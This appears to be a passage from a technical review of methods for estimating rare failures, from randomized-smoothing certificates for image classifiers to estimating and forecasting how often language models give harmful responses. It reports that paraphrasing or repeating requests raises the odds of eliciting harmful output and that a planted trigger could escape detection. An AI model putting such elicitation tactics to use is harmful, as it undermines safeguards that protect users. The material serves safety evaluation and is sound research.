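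An auditor can't expect useful certificates from adding noise to the inputs of a model that was trained without it. The theorem holds for any base classifier, but such a model usually misclassifies noisy images. The Laplace-bridged paper compares earlier methods on CIFAR-10, including smoothing with uniform noise. At an l1 radius of 0.5, certified accuracy with uniform noise was 69.8% for a model trained on noisy images and 10.2% for one trained without noise, about the same as guessing.

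The certificate also applies only to the smoothed model. *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (2026), which extends smoothing beyond classification, warns against using it where the output must match the original model's, as in physics simulations.

Hu and colleagues object that smoothing can certify an image wrongly. They consider even an error rate below 0.1% unacceptable for security-critical uses, and say that reducing it takes many more samples. In the best case, however, when all the samples agree, lowering the allowed error rate α from one in a thousand to one in a billion takes only three times as many samples for the same radius. With 100,000 samples, the same change reduces the largest radius from 3.8σ to 3.5σ.

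Their own certificates have no sampling error and need only one pass through the network, but they cover fewer images. At an l2 radius of 1 on ImageNet, their two-billion-parameter model is certifiably correct on 22.4% of images, compared with 37% for a smoothed ResNet-50 from 2019.

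## Estimating rare outputs of language models

A language model reads a prompt and writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The methods for estimating how often a classifier fails can also estimate how often a language model produces an unwanted output. The input model becomes a distribution over prompts, and the event becomes a specified unwanted output, such as a particular next word or a response that a second program, called a judge, labels as harmful. Even tiny probabilities matter at the current scale of use. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that a model that receives a million prompts a day, with a one-in-a-million chance of harm on each, will produce about one harmful response a day.

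The small random steps of multilevel splitting have no direct equivalent in text, because a pixel can change by 0.001 but no token is 0.001 away from "cat". Most systems also choose each token at random from the model's probabilities, so the same prompt can get a thousand refusals and then an answer. One can therefore estimate how many prompts can lead to the unwanted output, or how often a single prompt does.

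Text also has no natural perturbation ball. Changing each pixel in an image of a 3 by at most 0.1 still leaves a 3, but changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. The evaluator has to specify a distribution over prompts instead, and the estimate applies only to that distribution.

A judge adds its own errors to the estimate. If it wrongly flags one harmless response in 10,000, no amount of sampling will reveal that the true rate of harm is one in a million.

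### Searching for prompts or extrapolating

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, started with a version of the problem small enough to check. They removed the randomness by always taking the most probable next token, and estimated how often that token would be a chosen target token. This makes the model a classifier with 48,262 classes, one for each token.

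They used transformers, the standard design for language models, with one, two and four layers. Their eight prompt distributions included strings of English words and fragments of Python code, with each token drawn independently. For each distribution they chose up to 256 targets with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, which they had measured with 4.3 billion plain samples. Each estimator could run the model about 65,536 times, too few for plain sampling to find most targets even once.

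Two of their estimators use importance sampling, so they search for prompts that produce the target. Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) changes the distribution at each position i of the prompt to

qᵢ(v) ∝ pᵢ(v) exp( sᵢ(v)/T ),

where pᵢ(v) is the original probability of token v and T controls the strength of the change. The term sᵢ(v) uses gradients to estimate how much v raises the target's score. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) walks through whole prompts, replacing one token at a time, and can find tokens that work only in combination.

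The other two estimators extrapolate, so they don't need to find such a prompt. Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD) fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target's score and the highest score, much as RoMA does for images. Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) takes each prompt's activations, the 512 internal numbers from which the model computes its final scores, and splits them into two uncorrelated parts. It combines every first part with every second part, so 65,536 prompts give 4.3 billion combinations, and then counts how many combinations would produce the target.

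If both parts contribute equally to the target, QLD needs about 1/√p prompts instead of 1/p, or 10⁴ instead of 10⁸ when p is 10⁻⁸. But QLD treats the two parts as independent, and uncorrelated quantities can still be dependent. With many more samples, QLD stopped improving while still less accurate than importance sampling, which suggests that the independence assumption was the main problem.

The table gives the average losses, and lower is better. The loss is r − ln r − 1, where r is the true probability divided by the estimate.

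| Method | Access needed | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | none | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| GLD | scores | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | activations and final weights | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | gradients | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | gradients | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did better than extrapolation on all three models, but it was not very accurate. An estimator that was always 3.9 times too low, or always 11 times too high, would have a loss of 1.5.

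A correction that an auditor couldn't make also lowered these losses. The loss is infinite for an estimate of zero, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's outputs with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other targets. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* repeats the comparison without this correction, using a loss that is finite at zero. The importance samplers often returned zero for the rarest targets.

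The same paper applies splitting to the activations, which can change in small steps, unlike prompts. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, splitting had the lowest loss on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with QLD on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more, QLD beat splitting because QLD tends to overestimate. The activations that splitting reaches may not correspond to any real prompt. The reference values are also noisy. At a probability of 10⁻⁹, 4.3 billion samples contain only about four hits, which gives a relative error of 48%.

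Wu and Hilton still see a use for extrapolation, because searching for a prompt that produces a rare output can be infeasible. Their example is a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its prompt, a scrambled code. Nobody can feasibly find a prompt that produces a given code, but the code's probability is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random. This works because we know how the model behaves. If a developer had planted a secret trigger, a search would probably miss it, and so would a curve fitted to activations from ordinary prompts.

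### Splitting over prompts without internal access

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) applies splitting to prompts using only the model's responses. The method draws 200 numbers from a standard normal distribution and converts them into a 40-token prompt using the token vectors of a small public model. Splitting then moves the numbers in small steps, and the prompt changes whenever a different token becomes the closest match. The score is a property of the response, such as its length.

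Eshra and colleagues estimated how often a response reaches 20,000 tokens, a length that wastes computation. For GPT-5.4, the estimate was 1.3%, from 1,900 queries. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at its high reasoning setting, it was 0.034%, from 3,700 queries. At that rate, plain sampling with the same number of queries would produce about one such response on average. In four comparisons on other models, the average of five runs agreed with plain sampling. They make no claim about accuracy at much smaller probabilities.

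These results don't measure failure rates for real users, because the method doesn't require the prompts to resemble what people type. Sonnet's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts. The results also depend heavily on the choice of public model. For Nemotron Nano 9B, the probability of an overlong response was 54.5% with one public model and 0.9% with another. Eshra and colleagues therefore present their results as a way to compare models on a common set of prompts.

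### One prompt, many responses

When the prompt is fixed, only the response is random. Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests to several models trained to refuse such requests. With Llama-3.1-8B, always taking the most probable token produced harmful responses to 1.6% of the requests. Sampling 10,000 responses to each request produced at least one harmful response for 74% of them.

Angell and colleagues estimate such probabilities with importance sampling, drawing responses from an altered copy of the model that misbehaves more often. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling, but it requires the model's weights.

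They checked the results against 10,000 plain samples per request and left out requests that produced no harmful response in those samples. The check therefore doesn't cover their smallest estimates, such as 5 × 10⁻¹².

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, use a form of splitting on unfinished responses:

1. Start many responses to the same prompt, with equal weights that sum to 1.
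2. Pause after a few tokens and group the responses by how likely they seem to end in the unwanted output.
3. Copy or discard responses until each group has about the same number, and share the group's total weight equally among them.
4. Continue writing, and repeat until the responses are complete.
5. Add up the weights of the responses that show the unwanted output.

The model itself writes each continuation, so the method needs no Metropolis–Hastings moves, and the estimate is unbiased however one groups the responses.

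The best versions were only about twice as efficient as plain sampling on a story-writing model with 33 million parameters and a toxic-story probability of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵. Grouping by the toxicity score alone was 0.38 times as efficient as plain sampling, probably because the toxicity of an unfinished story poorly predicts how toxic the finished story will be. The best versions grouped the early text by the model's activations, so they need access to the model's internals.

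Liu and colleagues report errors of 4% and 1% for two of these versions, but errors this small must be partly luck. Each is the error in an average of 40 runs, and single runs varied by more than the estimate itself, so even the average would typically be off by about 25%. The reference value also has a relative error of 28%, because it comes from only about 13 toxic stories in a million samples.

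Splitting has a clearer advantage when the definition of harm changes after the test. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold until the event was 6.6 times as common, and reused the old samples. Angell and colleagues' importance sampling method gave an estimate 58% too low because its samples were concentrated on the original event. The splitting estimates were within about 14% of the reference.

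### Forecasting the worst prompt

A developer who can test a thousand prompts may need to know what will happen with a hundred thousand. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) measures each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. It then forecasts Q(n), the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds, which is roughly the highest among n prompts.

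The forecast uses extreme value theory, as CLEVER does, but with the Gumbel law. The steps are:

1. Convert each elicitation probability p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which has no upper limit as p approaches 1.
2. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to the logarithm of the share of prompts above each one: ln Pr[ψ > y] ≈ b − ay.
3. Set that share to 1/n and solve for y, which gives y = (ln n + b)/a. (The published formula has the wrong sign for b.)
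4. Convert back to a probability.

The result is a power law:

−ln Q(n) = C n^(−1/a), with C = e^(−b/a).

Suppose that one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁹, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10⁻⁶. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 9 to 6. The power law predicts that it will shrink by a third again with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts, so Q is 10⁻⁴ for 10,000 prompts and about 0.002 for 100,000.

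Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. They used a language model to write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical or biological substances. The forecasts used 100 to 1,000 of these prompts to predict the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The table compares the forecasts' average errors, in powers of ten, with those from a normal curve fitted to all the scores.

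| Quantity | Gumbel tail | Normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the worst prompt | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one bad response | 1.3 | 2.5 |

For the worst prompt, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, so the other 28% must have been off by more than three powers of ten on average. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous kind of error. For forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000, the share within a factor of ten rose to 86%.

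The forecasts in the last row extend to 500,000 prompts, but Jones and colleagues simulated these by drawing repeatedly from the same 100,000. A real deployment would also include new prompts.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence, which takes a single pass through the model but doesn't count other wordings of the same information. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 responses per prompt and checked them for a key term. Their forecasts for up to 10,000 prompts had an average error of 0.17 powers of ten, compared with 0.47 for assuming that the worst prompt in the evaluation would remain the worst.

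### When deployment differs from the evaluation

Like RoMA's fitted curve, the fitted line can't reveal a separate group of failures that is missing from the sample. If one prompt in 10,000 belongs to such a group, an evaluation of 1,000 prompts will probably include none of them, but a deployment with 90,000 would include about nine. Jones and colleagues' prompts for each question came from one model following one or two sets of instructions, so they probably included fewer unusual prompts than real traffic does.

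A small error in the slope also causes a larger error in the forecast the further one extrapolates. In the example above, the worst prompt reaches an elicitation probability of 50% at about 2 × 10¹⁰ prompts. If each tenfold increase in the number of prompts shrank the exponent by a quarter instead of a third, reaching 50% would take about 1,000 times as many prompts. The two slopes differ by about 30%, and even the best slope estimate from ten values is typically off by that much.

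The forecasts also assume that deployment prompts come from the same distribution as the evaluation prompts. Jones and colleagues did not test the forecasts when the distributions differ, but Angell and colleagues' results suggest that even rewording a request can change the probability of a harmful response. They had another model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the estimated probability of a harmful response rose from 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ for the original to 0.28 for the worst paraphrase.

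Angell and colleagues then used 30% of these paraphrases to accurately predict the worst case among the other 70%. But they split the paraphrases at random, so most requests probably had versions in both sets, and the larger set was only 2.3 times the size of the smaller one. This made the test much easier than predicting responses to new kinds of request.

Failures are harder still to forecast when users search for them, and Jones and colleagues did not study users who adapt their prompts to the model's responses. Even a short search could help such users, since the paraphrases reached 0.28 in only 25 attempts, none of them designed to get around the model's safeguards. A user can also repeat a prompt that almost never works. If its elicitation probability is 0.002, sending it 1,000 times has about an 86% chance of producing the unwanted behaviour at least once.

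Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to measure elicitation probabilities during deployment and updating the forecast as new prompts arrive. This would help with gradual changes in use, but a determined user might elicit a rare output before the forecast was updated.
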